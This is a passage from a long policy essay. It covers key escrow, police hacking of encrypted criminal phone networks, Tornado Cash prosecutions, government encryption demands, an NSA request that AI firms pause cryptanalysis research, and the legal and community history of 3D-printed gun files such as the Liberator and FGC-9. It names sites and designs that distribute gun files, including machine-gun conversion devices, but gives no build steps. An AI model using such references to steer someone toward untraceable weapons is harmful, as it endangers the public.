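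A phone receiving a Clipper call was supposed to refuse it if the access field was invalid. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, tested a prototype from the NSA and found that this check was too weak. A determined user could keep Clipper's strong encryption while making the access field useless to police. The flaw did not expose ordinary users' calls, but it undermined the scheme's purpose, since criminals had the most reason to exploit it. Outsiders could not examine the chip's secret cipher until the NSA declassified it in 1998.

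Nearly all the public comments on the proposed standard opposed it. AT&T sold few Clipper phones outside the government, and the programme had effectively ended by 1996.

Supporters of guaranteed access argue that it preserves a power police already had. A judge can authorise officers to search a house or tap a telephone, and supporters see no reason why a product's design should put the same evidence out of reach in a murder or child abuse case. They say that splitting the keys and requiring a court order would keep the power within its old limits.

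Opponents reply that an access system creates a new target. The National Research Council classed the protection of banks, power grids and air traffic control against hostile countries and criminals as a matter of national security, so weakening civilian encryption also harms national security. Attackers have also used access systems built for others. From 2004 to 2005 unknown intruders used the lawful wiretapping equipment in Vodafone's Greek network to tap the phones of about 100 people, including the prime minister. In 2015 Juniper Networks found that someone had made unauthorised changes to its firewall software, replacing the constant that controlled its Dual EC generator. This could have let them decrypt customers' traffic.

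Neither of those systems was key escrow, so they do not prove that a well-designed escrow scheme would fail, but they show that requiring a court order restrains honest officials and does not stop an intruder. Guaranteed access also covers only products that comply. Criminals can install published software that has no access field, and they would have more reason to do so than anyone else.

### How police reached encrypted criminals

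Ransomware is malicious software that encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can demand payment for the key. In 1996 the cryptographers Adam Young and Moti Yung published a paper that described how public-key cryptography could be used for extortion and proposed countermeasures. Large-scale ransomware came much later, after cryptocurrency had given criminals a convenient way to collect ransoms, so the paper probably contributed less to it than cryptocurrency did. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, estimated that victims paid about $1.25 billion in 2023 and $814 million in 2024.

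Police have gone after the gangs' servers and money. From July 2022 the FBI spent about six months inside the Hive gang's network and gave more than 300 victims under attack the keys to recover their files. In February 2024 an international operation against the LockBit gang took down 34 servers and froze more than 200 cryptocurrency accounts. American investigators also recovered about half the value of the ransom that Colonial Pipeline, a US fuel company, paid in 2021. None of these operations required restricting the ciphers, which banks and hospitals also use.

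Police treated encrypted phone networks in much the same way. EncroChat sold modified phones whose main attraction was secret messaging. In 2020 French investigators, working with Dutch police, installed software on the phones that collected messages directly from the devices, where encryption did not protect them. Europol reported in June 2023 that the operation had led to 6,558 arrests worldwide and the seizure or freezing of nearly €900 million. Investigators had analysed about 115 million conversations among more than 60,000 users.

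Sky ECC was larger, with about 170,000 users. Belgian, French and Dutch investigators monitored about 70,000 of them from mid-February 2021 until a series of raids that March. US prosecutors then charged the company's chief executive with helping drug traffickers avoid the police.

The FBI secretly ran the phone company ANOM from the start, and each phone sent police a copy of every message. Criminals bought about 12,000 of the devices, partly because police had closed rival networks. When the operation ended in June 2021, Europol reported more than 800 arrests and seizures that included over eight tonnes of cocaine and $48 million in various currencies.

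Courts have punished sellers who knowingly served criminals. Vincent Ramos, who ran a network called Phantom Secure, pleaded guilty in the United States to racketeering conspiracy and received nine years in prison in 2019. His phones used PGP, but prosecutors did not charge Zimmermann or anyone else who had published the software. Authorities could shut down the phone companies because they had staff, servers and dependent customers, all of which a published algorithm lacks.

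Arrest totals measure police activity and are weak evidence of how much crime fell. When a network shuts down, its users can move to another, or to a free app whose developer keeps almost no records. The methods also put many people under surveillance at once, and defendants across Europe have challenged the EncroChat evidence. In April 2024 the European Union's highest court allowed national authorities to share that evidence under certain conditions. It also required criminal courts to disregard evidence that a defendant cannot effectively comment on, if that evidence is likely to strongly influence the verdict.

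### Tornado Cash and liability for code

Tornado Cash is harder to classify as either a company or a publication. Its developers released programs that run on the Ethereum blockchain, a shared public ledger. People deposit cryptocurrency in a common pool and later withdraw it to a different address. A cryptographic proof shows that they are entitled to the money without revealing which deposit was theirs. In 2020 the developers gave up their ability to change the core programs, and after that nobody could alter the pools or shut them down.

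The US Treasury imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash in August 2022, alleging that people had used it to launder more than $7 billion, including money stolen by North Korean hackers. In November 2024 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that the Treasury had exceeded its powers, because sanctions law let it block property and programs that nobody can own or control are not property. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025. The ruling was based on the wording of a statute, so it did not extend the earlier court decisions on encryption code as speech.

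The criminal cases concerned what the developers did besides publishing. Prosecutors accused Roman Storm, a co-founder of Tornado Cash, of running and profiting from a business that included a website and a system for processing withdrawals. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted him of conspiring to operate an unlicensed money-transmitting business. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, in *Founder Of Tornado Cash Crypto Mixing Service Convicted*, said the business had moved more than $1 billion in criminal proceeds. According to Willkie's *Tornado Cash cofounder convicted* (2025), which cites the verdict form, the jury could not agree on the two more serious charges, conspiracy to launder money and conspiracy to violate sanctions. Prosecutors could bring those charges again because the jury had not acquitted him of them. Storm asked the judge to set the conviction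 aside.

In May 2024, a Dutch court had convicted another developer, Alexey Pertsev, of money laundering and sentenced him to 64 months in prison, and he appealed. The judges held him responsible for a tool he had helped design without adequate barriers to abuse. That reasoning comes much closer than the New York verdict to making developers liable for the code itself.

Bitcoin Fog, by contrast, was a conventional mixing service that took customers' money into its own accounts. The D.C. Circuit upheld the conviction of its operator, Roman Sterlingov, in September 2026. Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction* describes an appeal that centered on where prosecutors could bring the case and whether the forensic evidence linking him to the service was reliable, and nobody had to decide whether publishing software is a crime.

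Weeks after Storm's conviction, a senior Justice Department official, Matthew Galeotti, said that "merely writing code, without ill-intent, is not a crime". This is prosecution policy, which a later administration could change. In the United States, publishing privacy software remains much safer than running a service with it, but the courts have not settled what separates the two.

### Britain and the European Union

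Governments continued to demand guaranteed access after police succeeded against the phone networks. Hacking a network takes months of work and does not let police read a particular suspect's messages on demand.

In January 2025 the British government secretly ordered Apple to provide access to cloud backups protected by Advanced Data Protection, an optional feature that encrypts them with keys Apple does not hold. Apple withdrew the feature from Britain the next month rather than build an access system. A tribunal then refused the government's request to keep even the basic facts of the dispute secret. In August 2025 the US Director of National Intelligence said that Britain had agreed to drop its demand, but newspapers reported in October that it had issued a new order limited to British users. At the start of 2026 British customers still could not turn the feature on.

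In the European Union, the debate over encryption has mainly been about child sexual abuse material. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a law that would let authorities order messaging services to scan for it, including services with end-to-end encryption, where only the sender and recipient hold the keys. On those services, scanning would have to happen on the user's device, before messages are encrypted. Supporters argued that abusers would otherwise go undetected. Critics answered that software that can search for one kind of content could search for others, and that errors would expose innocent people's private messages.

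The European Parliament voted in 2023 to exclude end-to-end encrypted messages. In November 2025 the member states also dropped compulsory scanning from their version, although they wanted to keep a temporary rule that lets companies scan voluntarily. The two sides took these positions into negotiations in 2026. Separately, the Commission planned a technology roadmap on encryption for 2026, in which it would look for ways to give police lawful access without weakening security, as governments had been doing since Clipper thirty years earlier.

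### The NSA's request to AI companies

The NSA had raised the problem of dangerous research results with the study group, and it returned to the problem in 2026, this time concerned mostly with a few AI companies. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the government about unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The Trump administration asked them to pause this work. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal it.

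VandeHei could not establish whether all the companies had complied. But according to The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters report based on two unnamed sources, all three did. Anthropic's research had been on hold since October, and Google's had nearly stopped in November. The sources also said the NSA was considering security clearances for people doing sensitive cryptography work in the industry, and a requirement that it see significant findings first. Reuters could not determine whether these rules would be legally binding.

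On 2 December the NSA and two other US government bodies publicly confirmed that AI companies had made discoveries affecting some encryption in use. Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that the three bodies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but that the NSA urged operators of the government's most sensitive networks to move to post-quantum encryption faster.

Three days later OpenAI and Anthropic (2026) said in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the encryption that protects the internet. The companies had reported the findings to the government and restricted access to them, and they would not publish their methods. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. They did not mention a pause. The weaknesses do not affect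 NIST's post-quantum standards, and both companies planned to move their systems to post-quantum encryption by the first half of 2027.

Much of this follows the norm of coordinated disclosure. Anthropic had published its attacks on HAWK and reduced AES, which threatened no working systems, and withheld findings that did affect encryption in use. But a software company can repair a programming error with an update, whereas a weakness in the mathematics forces users to replace the encryption, which can take years. The companies also set no date for publication. Until they publish, outside cryptographers cannot check the results in the ways that Green described, and everyone else has to trust the companies and the NSA about how serious the danger is.

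The conditions that made review workable in 1981 have partly returned, because a few companies run the most capable models and the NSA can deal with each of them directly. Davida's worry also applies again, since a voluntary pause may turn into compulsory review. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that the government was right to decide how companies conduct such research and who sees the results.

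Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, opposed slowing the research itself. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, supported cooperation with security agencies and careful disclosure when a discovery threatens systems in use. But she argued that cryptography became strong through decades of open attack and review, and that nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few AI laboratories. If American companies stop looking, others may find the same weaknesses first. Goldwasser has a commercial interest, having co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument does not depend on it.

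Her case is weaker when it comes to the risk of theft. Nobody can steal a discovery that a laboratory never makes, so a pause offers some protection that careful disclosure does not. But a pause does not help with the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI have already found, which will stay dangerous until users replace the affected encryption. Users will have to do that without knowing whether someone else has found the same flaws.

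## The Liberator pistol and the legal fight over publishing gun files

In 2000, the Commerce Department began letting authors publish encryption code if they notified it by email. Thirteen years later, in early May 2013, a Texas group called Defense Distributed posted the design files for a plastic pistol called the Liberator. It held a single shot and was fragile, but anyone with a suitable 3D printer could make one without a serial number or a background check. Cody Wilson, the group's founder, meant the release as a political act. He named the gun after a cheap pistol that the United States had built during the Second World War for resistance fighters in occupied Europe.

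### Posting as a form of export

After two days and about 100,000 downloads, the State Department told Defense Distributed to take the files down because posting them might have broken weapons export rules. The company complied, but users had already copied the files to The Pirate Bay, a file-sharing site whose operators said they would not remove them.

The department's theory resembled the one it had used against PGP. The Munitions List covered firearms and the technical data for making them, and giving such data to a foreigner counted as an export. Because foreigners can open a public web page, the department treated posting the files as exporting them to every country. The rules exempted information in the public domain, but officials held that an author needed their approval to put controlled data there, so Defense Distributed couldn't qualify for the exemption just by publishing the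 files.

The company replied that a design file is speech and that requiring approval to post one is a prior restraint. It asked the department to classify its files, as Karn had done with his diskette, and waited almost two years for an answer. In May 2015, before the answer came, it sued together with the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group whose members wanted the files.

### The refused injunction and the settlement

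The plaintiffs asked for a preliminary injunction that would have let them publish while the case continued. In September 2016 the Fifth Circuit (2016) voted two to one to uphold a lower court's refusal. The majority reasoned that wrongly blocking publication would deprive the company of some years of speech, but that if the court wrongly allowed it, the files would "remain online essentially forever" (quoted in 600 Camp's *Have gun, will enjoin*, 2016). The majority considered the second mistake worse because foreign enemies could use the files.

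That reasoning applied better to the new files the company wanted to post than to the Liberator, which had been on other websites for three years. It also let the court avoid the main dispute. Weinberg, in *An Early Look at How Courts Think About Exporting*, notes that the ruling did not settle whether files are free speech or what counts as exporting something digital. In March 2017 the full court declined to rehear the case. The dissenting opinion in the Fifth Circuit's *Defense Distributed v. United States* criticised the majority for skipping the First Amendment question and relying on a "mere assertion" of a national security interest.

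The government was winning the case when it agreed to settle in April 2018. The Justice Department's *Brief for the Respondents in Opposition* (2017) had urged the Supreme Court not to take the case, and the Court turned it down in January 2018. Earlier in the month of the settlement, the government was still telling the trial court that printed weapons posed unique threats to world peace and national security. According to the Duke Center for Firearms Law's *Litigation Highlight* (2019), the State Department promised to change the Munitions List temporarily so that the company could distribute its files immediately, and to send a letter authorising publication.

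No court had forced the government to give up the restrictions. The Washington Free Beacon reported that when several states challenged the settlement, government lawyers argued that the case concerned exports to foreigners, not whether Americans could print guns for themselves. But that had been equally true while the government was defending the restrictions, so it doesn't explain why officials gave them up.

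### The states' lawsuits and the Commerce rule

Defense Distributed put its files back online on 27 July 2018. Eight states and the District of Columbia sued in Seattle, and on 31 July Judge Robert Lasnik temporarily blocked the settlement. In his final ruling, the Western District of Washington's *State of Washington et al v. United States Department of State* (2019), Lasnik noted the government's earlier argument that exporting such information would make armed conflict more likely, and held that the department had not adequately explained its change of position.

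By then officials were planning a broader change, and in January 2020 they moved most non-military firearms from the State Department's list to the Commerce Department's, as Clinton had done with encryption. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security cited the large world market for guns used in hunting and target shooting. It said this was not deregulation, because exporters would still need authorisation to send the guns to any country.

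The files were different because Commerce's rules do not cover most published information. *The Commerce Department Could Hold the Key to Preventing the Proliferation*, from the gun-control group Everytown, repeated the states' warning that the transfer "would effectively deregulate" gun files.

Commerce had tried to meet that objection with a special rule, which remains in force in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations. Software or technology for producing a firearm, or its frame or receiver (the main body of the gun), stays under export control even after someone posts it online if it is ready to load into a 3D printer or a computer-controlled machine tool. Posting such a file publicly therefore requires a licence. The rule does not cover drawings in printed books or files for an ammunition magazine alone. Files that need converting before printing are harder to classify,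 so designers can argue that the rule does not cover them.

Twenty-two states and the District of Columbia sued again. In March 2020 Judge Richard Jones ordered the State Department to keep control of files for 3D-printed guns while the rest of the transfer to the Commerce Department went ahead. The Ninth Circuit reversed him by two votes to one in *State of Washington v. U.S. Dept. of State* (2021). Judge Ryan Nelson held that Congress had barred courts from reviewing decisions to remove items from the Munitions List. In the 1990s a similar bar had protected officials who kept encryption on the list. A letter to President Biden, published by Senator Markey's office, noted that the court never considered whether the new policy was sound. The ruling took effect on 26 May 2021, giving Commerce control of the files (Federal Register, 2021).

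### New Jersey's ban

Federal export law concerns foreigners, so it does little to restrict sharing gun files among Americans. New Jersey tried to stop such sharing directly. In July 2018 its attorney general threatened to sue Defense Distributed if it kept publishing files for use by the state's residents. In November the legislature made it a crime to distribute digital files that "may be used to program" a 3D printer to make a gun, a magazine or another component. The ban applies to files sent to anyone in New Jersey who is not registered or licensed as a gun manufacturer. Edwards (2026) explains in *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case* that a host could face charges over a New Jersey download even if its server was in Texas or overseas.

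The company's challenge moved for years between courts in Texas and New Jersey, which disagreed about where it belonged. The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New Jersey, ruled in February 2026. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, Krause (2026) separated whether the First Amendment covers a piece of code from whether the government has a good enough reason to restrict it. In *Junger*, the Sixth Circuit had accepted that source code was covered and left its function for the second question. Krause considered function in the first. Under the ruling, anyone who invokes the First Amendment must show that the restricted use of the code communicates ideas, and purely functional code is not covered.

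Krause rejected *Junger*'s comparison with a musical score, because playing music is always expressive but running code may not be. She borrowed a counterexample from the law professor Orin Kerr, who argued that robbing a bank is not protected speech even if it is the best way to teach someone how to do it. In her view, judges should look at the code's technical form, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, what the code is for and what it conveys.

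She also drew on *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, a 2001 Second Circuit case about a program for unlocking encrypted DVDs. That court accepted that code can be speech when one programmer shares it with another, but upheld the ban on distributing the program because the law targeted what the program did.

Krause did not decide whether gun files are speech, because Defense Distributed's complaint listed many file types without explaining what each contained or what ideas it conveyed. The trial judge had offered the company a chance to add those details, and it had declined. The court therefore dismissed the case without considering whether the statute was a prior restraint.

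Lawyers have drawn different conclusions from the ruling. The title of Everytown Law's *In Groundbreaking Decision, Third Circuit Finds No Constitutional Barrier to Regulating Distribution* (2026) goes further than the opinion. The Second Amendment Foundation's *SAF FILES PETITION FOR REHEARING IN NEW JERSEY 3D PRINTING LAWSUIT* (2026) blames the defeat largely on technicalities. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) identifies some good news for technology companies, since the Third Circuit accepted for the first time that the First Amendment can cover code. New Jersey's ban survives for now, but a plaintiff who described the files in more detail might do better.

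The company has asked the Supreme Court to take the case. *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (Blackman and Flores, 2026) argues that the files convey technical, artistic and political information, much as blueprints do, and cannot make anything unless someone supplies a printer, other software, materials and judgement. It also argues that judges should consider a file's function only after accepting that the First Amendment covers the file.

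The comparison with blueprints is stronger for design files that a person can open, study and alter than for files prepared for a machine. The company's own complaint described one category as "ready for insertion into" 3D printers, while Blackman and Flores say only that some files of this kind "can be prepared for manufacturing equipment".

New Jersey at first chose not to respond. The Court asked it for a response on 24 September, a request that Edwards says can be made if only one justice is interested. The Supreme Court's docket, *Defense Distributed, et al., Petitioners v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026), shows that the state filed its opposition on 25 November. As of 2 December the Court had not decided whether to hear the case.

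Two weeks after Krause's ruling, a federal judge in Florida found her approach persuasive and denied temporary relief to CTRLPew, a company that publishes material about printed guns. If the Supreme Court declines to hear the New Jersey case, code will start with stronger protection in the states covered by *Junger* than in those covered by Krause's opinion.

Delaware passed a ban similar to New Jersey's in 2021, while California lets government lawyers sue people who distribute gun-making code to residents who lack the right licence. Washington State prohibits sending a printable gun file to someone who is not legally allowed to have a gun, according to the Washington State Attorney General's Office. This rule is narrower, but a public website cannot follow it without checking its visitors.

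Defense Distributed won a case in August 2026 over the federal rule on unfinished gun parts (TechSpot, *Judge says ATF cannot decide when a piece of 3D-printed plastic*, 2026). The case did not settle whether anyone may publish gun files.

### Why gun files fared differently from encryption

Bernstein could show that cryptographers used source code to explain and test ideas. Gun designers also read and modify one another's files. The Liberator had an obvious political message too, which helps explain why the Victoria and Albert Museum in London acquired one. But most people outside the field see a gun file mainly as a way to make a gun. Under Krause's test, whether the First Amendment applies at all can depend on that purpose.

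Published ciphers also protect banks, hospitals and the people who use them, a defensive value that gun files lack. Supporters of printed guns say the guns are useful for self-defence, but any such benefit goes mainly to the person holding the gun, and most Americans who may legally own a gun can already buy a better one in a shop. The files add the most risk when they reach people who could not pass a background check, the group gun laws try hardest to exclude.

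That difference affected who lobbied for change. Software companies had lobbied for looser limits on encryption exports, but no comparable industry needed gun files to be freely available. Gun makers did want easier exports of ordinary firearms, and their trade association joined the Ninth Circuit case on the government's side. The files benefited from a transfer that officials justified by citing the trade in hunting and sporting guns.

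The legal outcomes also differ. Commerce's regulations generally exclude published information, but they list encryption code and printer-ready gun files next to each other as exceptions. An author can exempt published encryption code by meeting a few conditions, which require at most an email, but the rule on gun files has no such exemption. The federal government narrowed its control over gun files when it moved them to Commerce, but kept some.

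### Who supplied the files after each takedown

Court orders and legal threats repeatedly changed how Defense Distributed supplied its files, as Krause's opinion and the company's petition show.

| Period | How Defense Distributed supplied the files |
|---|---|
| Early May 2013 | Open download |
| May 2013 to July 2018 | Withdrawn from its website |
| 27 to 31 July 2018 | Open download |
| August to November 2018 | USB drives and memory cards sent by post |
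| November 2018 to 2020 | Withdrawn from its website |
| Since 2020 | Screened download, closed to people outside the United States and unlicensed people in New Jersey |

Throughout these years, other people kept copies of the Liberator files on file-sharing sites and on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, so a determined person could find them even when the company was obeying every order. Blackman and Flores say "millions of downloads" followed the company's releases in 2012–2013 and 2018. That figure comes from a party to the lawsuit and does not measure how many guns people made.

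The takedowns probably discouraged some casual visitors, who would have had to look elsewhere and trust a stranger's copy. Without download counts from the other sites, nobody can say how many gave up. There is better evidence that federal and state pressure affected hosting, by removing the files from the most visible supplier for long periods and pushing that supplier to screen its customers, while sites with no such checks carried the same designs. Designers have since published files for more capable guns, so controlling the Liberator matters less than it did in 2013.

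### Countries that punish possession

Some countries go further and punish people for having the files. In New South Wales, Australia, possessing a digital blueprint for making a gun has been a crime since 2015, with a maximum sentence of 14 years, although licensed manufacturers and some others have a defence. Canada created a narrower offence in 2023. Prosecutors must show that someone possessed the data for the purpose of making or trafficking guns, or distributed it knowing that others intended to use it that way.

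Possession laws let police act against a downloader even when the website is abroad and its owner ignores takedown requests, and before anyone has printed a gun. Japan punished Yoshitomo Imura without such a law, sentencing him to two years in prison in 2014, but only after he had printed several Liberators and posted video of them. Possession laws do not remove the files from the internet, and police can seldom find a file without searching someone's computer, so the laws are most useful against people already under suspicion.

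## Rules among gun designers and file-hosting sites

3D printing has two communities that outsiders often treat as one. Most owners of 3D printers make toys, household parts and models, and they share designs on general sites such as Thingiverse, MakerWorld and Cults3D, which restrict gun files. A much smaller movement designs guns and organises to publish the files. It calls itself GunCAD, after the computer-aided design software its members use.

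### What Deterrence Dispensed checks

In February 2019 several gun designers formed Deterrence Dispensed, an online collective whose name plays on that of Defense Distributed. By 2020 it claimed thousands of members, many of them in places where making a gun without a licence was illegal. According to *People v. The Gatalog Foundation, Inc., et al*, a complaint the California Attorney General filed in February 2026, the collective became a Florida corporation, the Gatalog Foundation, in 2021, and its online collection now holds more than 150 designs for guns and prohibited accessories. No court has yet tested the complaint's allegations, but much of its account of the group's rules comes from the group's own web pages.

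Those pages describe quality control much like that of a software project. Designers share drafts in a testing programme, other people verify them, and the group's leaders must approve a design before it joins the collection. Each release must include thorough documentation. The stated goal is for a stranger to be able to find the files and build a working gun. The testing also protects builders, since a badly designed gun can injure the person firing it. The state's investigators made a working handgun from one of the designs.

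Nobody checks who receives the files, which are free. According to the California Attorney General, the download pages don't require proof of a manufacturer's licence or block visitors from California, even though the state restricts distributing gun-making code. An analyst in the attorney general's office downloaded the whole collection in June 2024 and again in January 2026.

The Gatalog therefore meets one requirement of self-governance, because its leaders can refuse to publish a member's work. They use that power to reject designs that don't work. They could also reject designs that are especially useful to criminals, but the collection includes devices that turn semi-automatic guns into machine guns, which are illegal under US federal law.

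The movement's politics make a stricter policy unlikely. Basra (2024) writes in *Lawsuits, Rivalries, and Trolls* that many participants are hobbyists who enjoy the engineering, but that a central belief of the movement is that bearing arms is a universal human right and a safeguard against tyranny. A designer who believes that has little reason to refuse anyone. Asking downloaders for identification would also create a record of who might own a gun, which many of them want to keep from the government. A website that the complaint links to the Gatalog tells readers that an untraceable gun can give them "veto power on par with their government".

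Members hold one another to some standards. When a pseudonymous designer hinted that he had given a stranger's address as his own during a lawsuit, others criticised him for putting that person at risk. More of the disputes Basra describes are about money and credit. The Gatalog's leaders accuse Cody Wilson's site, DEFCAD, of profiting from other people's designs, and Wilson accuses them of wanting to charge for their own. In September 2024 the Gatalog's president, Matthew Larosiere, sued Wilson for copyright infringement, although Deterrence Dispensed had described itself as aligned with the anti-copyright movement.

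Both sites have also removed gun files because of copyright claims. Two designers had used the name or logo of Everytown, the gun-control group, on printable ammunition magazines. Everytown sued the designers, as well as the Gatalog and DEFCAD, and the defendants settled by agreeing to take down the infringing files. The case concerned Everytown's intellectual property, so it set no limit on publishing files for other magazines.

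### DEFCAD's paid and vetted access

DEFCAD is a partial exception to the rule that anyone may download. Besides screening out people abroad and unlicensed people in New Jersey, it charged members at least $60 a year in 2024.

Wilson's company, Defense Distributed, adopted these limits because of the law. The trial judge in the New Jersey case recorded that the company intends to make all its earlier files freely available again once that is legal (Shipp, 2023, *Defense Distributed v. Grewal*). The appeals opinion attached to Defense Distributed and Second Amendment Foundation's *Unopposed Application for an Extension of Time* (2026) likewise attributes the New Jersey exclusion to that state's statute. Legislators and officials therefore deserve most of the credit for the company's checks.

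The checks are also narrow. Basra and the courts describe conditions on residence, payment and, in New Jersey, a licence, but no background check. DEFCAD's open-source licence lets members modify the files and post them elsewhere, where the company's checks no longer apply.

Even this much vetting has drawn criticism of DEFCAD from within the movement. Supporters of the Gatalog accuse it of collecting too much personal information and of suffering a data breach. Wilson denies both. Whoever is right, rivals can attack a gun-file site for asking customers who they are, so competition between the sites tends to discourage screening.

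### Who has used the designs

The FGC-9 is a reliable gun whose designers published it for anyone to use. Jacob Duygu, a German designer who worked under a pseudonym, released it with Deterrence Dispensed in March 2020. FGC stands for "Fuck Gun Control", and the design uses no components that European Union law regulates.

Police have since recovered complete or partial FGC-9s in the European Union, Britain, Australia, New Zealand, Canada and several other places. In 2022 a member of a dissident Irish republican group carried one at an Easter parade. Basra reports that organised criminals across Western Europe and neo-Nazis in Finland have acquired guns from the wider movement. Members of the Finnish cell had shot at an African family's mailbox, and police caught them with four printed guns.

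Resistance fighters in Myanmar began using the same design after the army seized power in 2021. All3DP's *3D Printed Guns*, citing The Diplomat, calls theirs the first printed guns used in an armed conflict. Supporters of the movement can point to Myanmar as an example of the use they intended, which was to help people arm themselves against a dictatorship. But because the designers don't check who gets their designs, supplying those fighters also means supplying the Finnish cell.

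In the United States, the best-known case is the killing of Brian Thompson, the chief executive of UnitedHealthcare, in New York in December 2024. Police say the killer probably used a 3D-printed gun. The California Attorney General alleges that the gun had a printed silencer and was a version of a pistol design that the Gatalog distributes. After the killing, the Gatalog took credit for releasing the files for both.

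Peter Celentano, one of the movement's organisers and an administrator of Deterrence Dispensed, pleaded guilty in federal court in 2025 to illegally possessing machine guns. New York police had recovered more than 100 printed guns from him.

### How many printed guns police recover

The most widely cited figures cover all privately made firearms. US police recovered 1,629 suspected ghost guns in 2017 and 27,490 in 2023. ABC News' *Some people are making guns with 3D printers* (2026) notes that the Justice Department report behind these figures did not specify how many of the guns came from 3D printers. Many ghost guns came from kits of nearly finished parts, which sellers shipped without serial numbers or background checks. Some of the rise may also be due to police getting better at recognising and reporting such guns.

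Printed guns appear to have been a minority of ghost guns in San Francisco. Between 2022 and 2025, the city's police recovered hundreds of ghost guns in connection with crimes, and about 40 guns with printed components. Figures from one city can't establish the national share, and the share may be rising. A 2022 federal rule, which the Supreme Court upheld in March 2025, applied the same requirements to many gun kits as to finished guns, so people who want an untraceable gun now have more reason to print one.

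Everytown's *Printing Violence* (2025) cites a study that provides a better measure of printed guns specifically. Researchers searched media and police reports and found 186 cases worldwide, 110 of them in North America, in which police encountered printed guns between mid-2014 and August 2023. There were 13 times as many cases from 2020 to 2022 as in the previous three years. The count omits unreported guns, and greater press interest could account for part of the increase. The increase is still consistent with the Justice Department's finding that police are encountering printed guns more often.

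The timing also fits the growth in the supply of files. In a separate study, the same lead researcher found more than 1,000 distinct gun designs at about 2,100 places on the open web. Sharing accelerated in 2019, the year Deterrence Dispensed formed, and surged in 2021 and 2022. Better designs, cheaper printers and the publicity around both probably all contributed, but the data cannot separate their effects.

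### Everytown's case against the designers

Everytown wants laws that would make it impossible to print a gun, so its report is advocacy. Everytown describes the designers' community as "suffused with extremist sentiment". Its most damaging evidence concerns attitudes to misuse. When police displayed guns seized from a man accused of hitting a woman with a firearm, one designer proudly identified his own frames in the photograph and joked about the assault. Everytown also says that some releases come with advice on staying anonymous and avoiding detection.

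Such posts refute any claim that designers generally disapprove of misuse and merely lack the means to prevent it. They don't show how common the attitude is, because Everytown chose them to make its case. Everytown also relies on hateful anonymous posts that a radicalisation research centre attributed to Duygu by statistically comparing writing styles. Duygu had publicly presented himself as an opponent of racism, and he died in 2021, before the centre published its findings.

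The movement has replied mostly by appealing to rights. When California sued the Gatalog and its leaders, *Information Warfare* (2026), from the National Rifle Association's lobbying arm, NRA-ILA, accused officials of trying to expand their authority at the expense of the First and Second Amendments. In August 2026 a federal judge gave the movement some support, ruling in Defense Distributed's case over unfinished gun parts that the Second Amendment protects making guns privately.

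If that view prevails, a state may have to tolerate much of what the designers do. But a right to publish doesn't oblige anyone to publish everything, and nothing in NRA-ILA's argument prevents the Gatalog from choosing to leave out machine-gun parts. The two sides mostly agree on the facts about voluntary restraint. Everytown says the designers don't restrict who gets their guns, and many of the designers say they shouldn't.

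### Rules on general hosting sites

The owners of general file-sharing sites have less reason to accept gun files, since most of their users want something else. Thingiverse, owned by the printer company MakerBot, already had terms barring content that contributed to the creation of weapons. MakerBot enforced them in December 2012, after the Sandy Hook school shooting, by removing files for gun parts. The killer had used factory-made guns, and there had not yet been a well-known crime with a printed gun, but the public was angry about guns in general.

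Defense Distributed responded by opening DEFCAD the same month. The removal cleaned up Thingiverse, but it also gave gun designers a reason to build a site with no such rule, and Defense Distributed released the Liberator there five months later. Mainstream services repeatedly suspended Deterrence Dispensed, and it moved to others, including the messaging platform Keybase, which banned it after being bought by the video-call company Zoom. Its files ended up on Odysee, a video and file-sharing site that presents itself as a defender of free speech. California's lawsuit does not name Odysee as a defendant.

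*On the Generation and Mitigation of Harmful Geometry in Image-to-3D Models* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Thingiverse, Cults3D and MakerWorld have strict terms of service, moderate actively and remove files that break the rules. Cults3D also blocks searches for several well-known gun brands, including Glock and Beretta, though not all brands. Some creators put weapon components behind a paywall to earn money, which also deters casual users.

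Enforcement elsewhere is less consistent. Basra found that YouTube had left up some videos with instructions for making parts of the FGC-9 while removing others about printed guns that appeared to contain no instructions. Banned users can also return. In 2019 Senator Robert Menendez of New Jersey pressed Twitter to remove a prominent designer known as Ivan the Troll. Twitter eventually did so, but the designer came back under another name and published a design for a high-capacity magazine named after the senator.

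Prosecutors have pushed companies to go further. In July 2018, as Defense Distributed was putting its files back online, New Jersey's attorney general wrote to DreamHost, one of its internet service providers, that publishing them would violate DreamHost's acceptable-use policy and state law. He sent Cloudflare, another provider, a copy of the warning he had given Defense Distributed. A letter like this can be effective without a court order, because a provider with thousands of other customers has little to gain by defending one.

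In March 2025 the Manhattan District Attorney, Alvin Bragg, tried a similar approach with Creality, one of the largest makers of 3D printers. Police had seized its printers in several recent cases involving printed guns. According to Everytown, Bragg asked Creality to remove gun files from its cloud platform and to add technology to detect and stop attempts to print them. Because this was a request, Creality's main reasons to comply were concern for its reputation and the possibility of legislation.

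General file-hosting sites enforce rules that restrict gun files, which makes the files harder to find by accident. The rules have little effect on committed gun designers, who lose an account and open another elsewhere. For ordinary 3D-printing users, the rules come closer to self-governance, though companies write them and users have little say.

### Making the shape from a photograph

Moderation by hosts relies on people needing a file that someone else has uploaded. Image-to-3D models reduce that need because these AI systems can turn a picture of an object into a printable 3D shape. Liu and colleagues tested six of them, four open models and two commercial services, with pictures of knuckledusters, gun parts, replica guns, restricted keys and similar objects.

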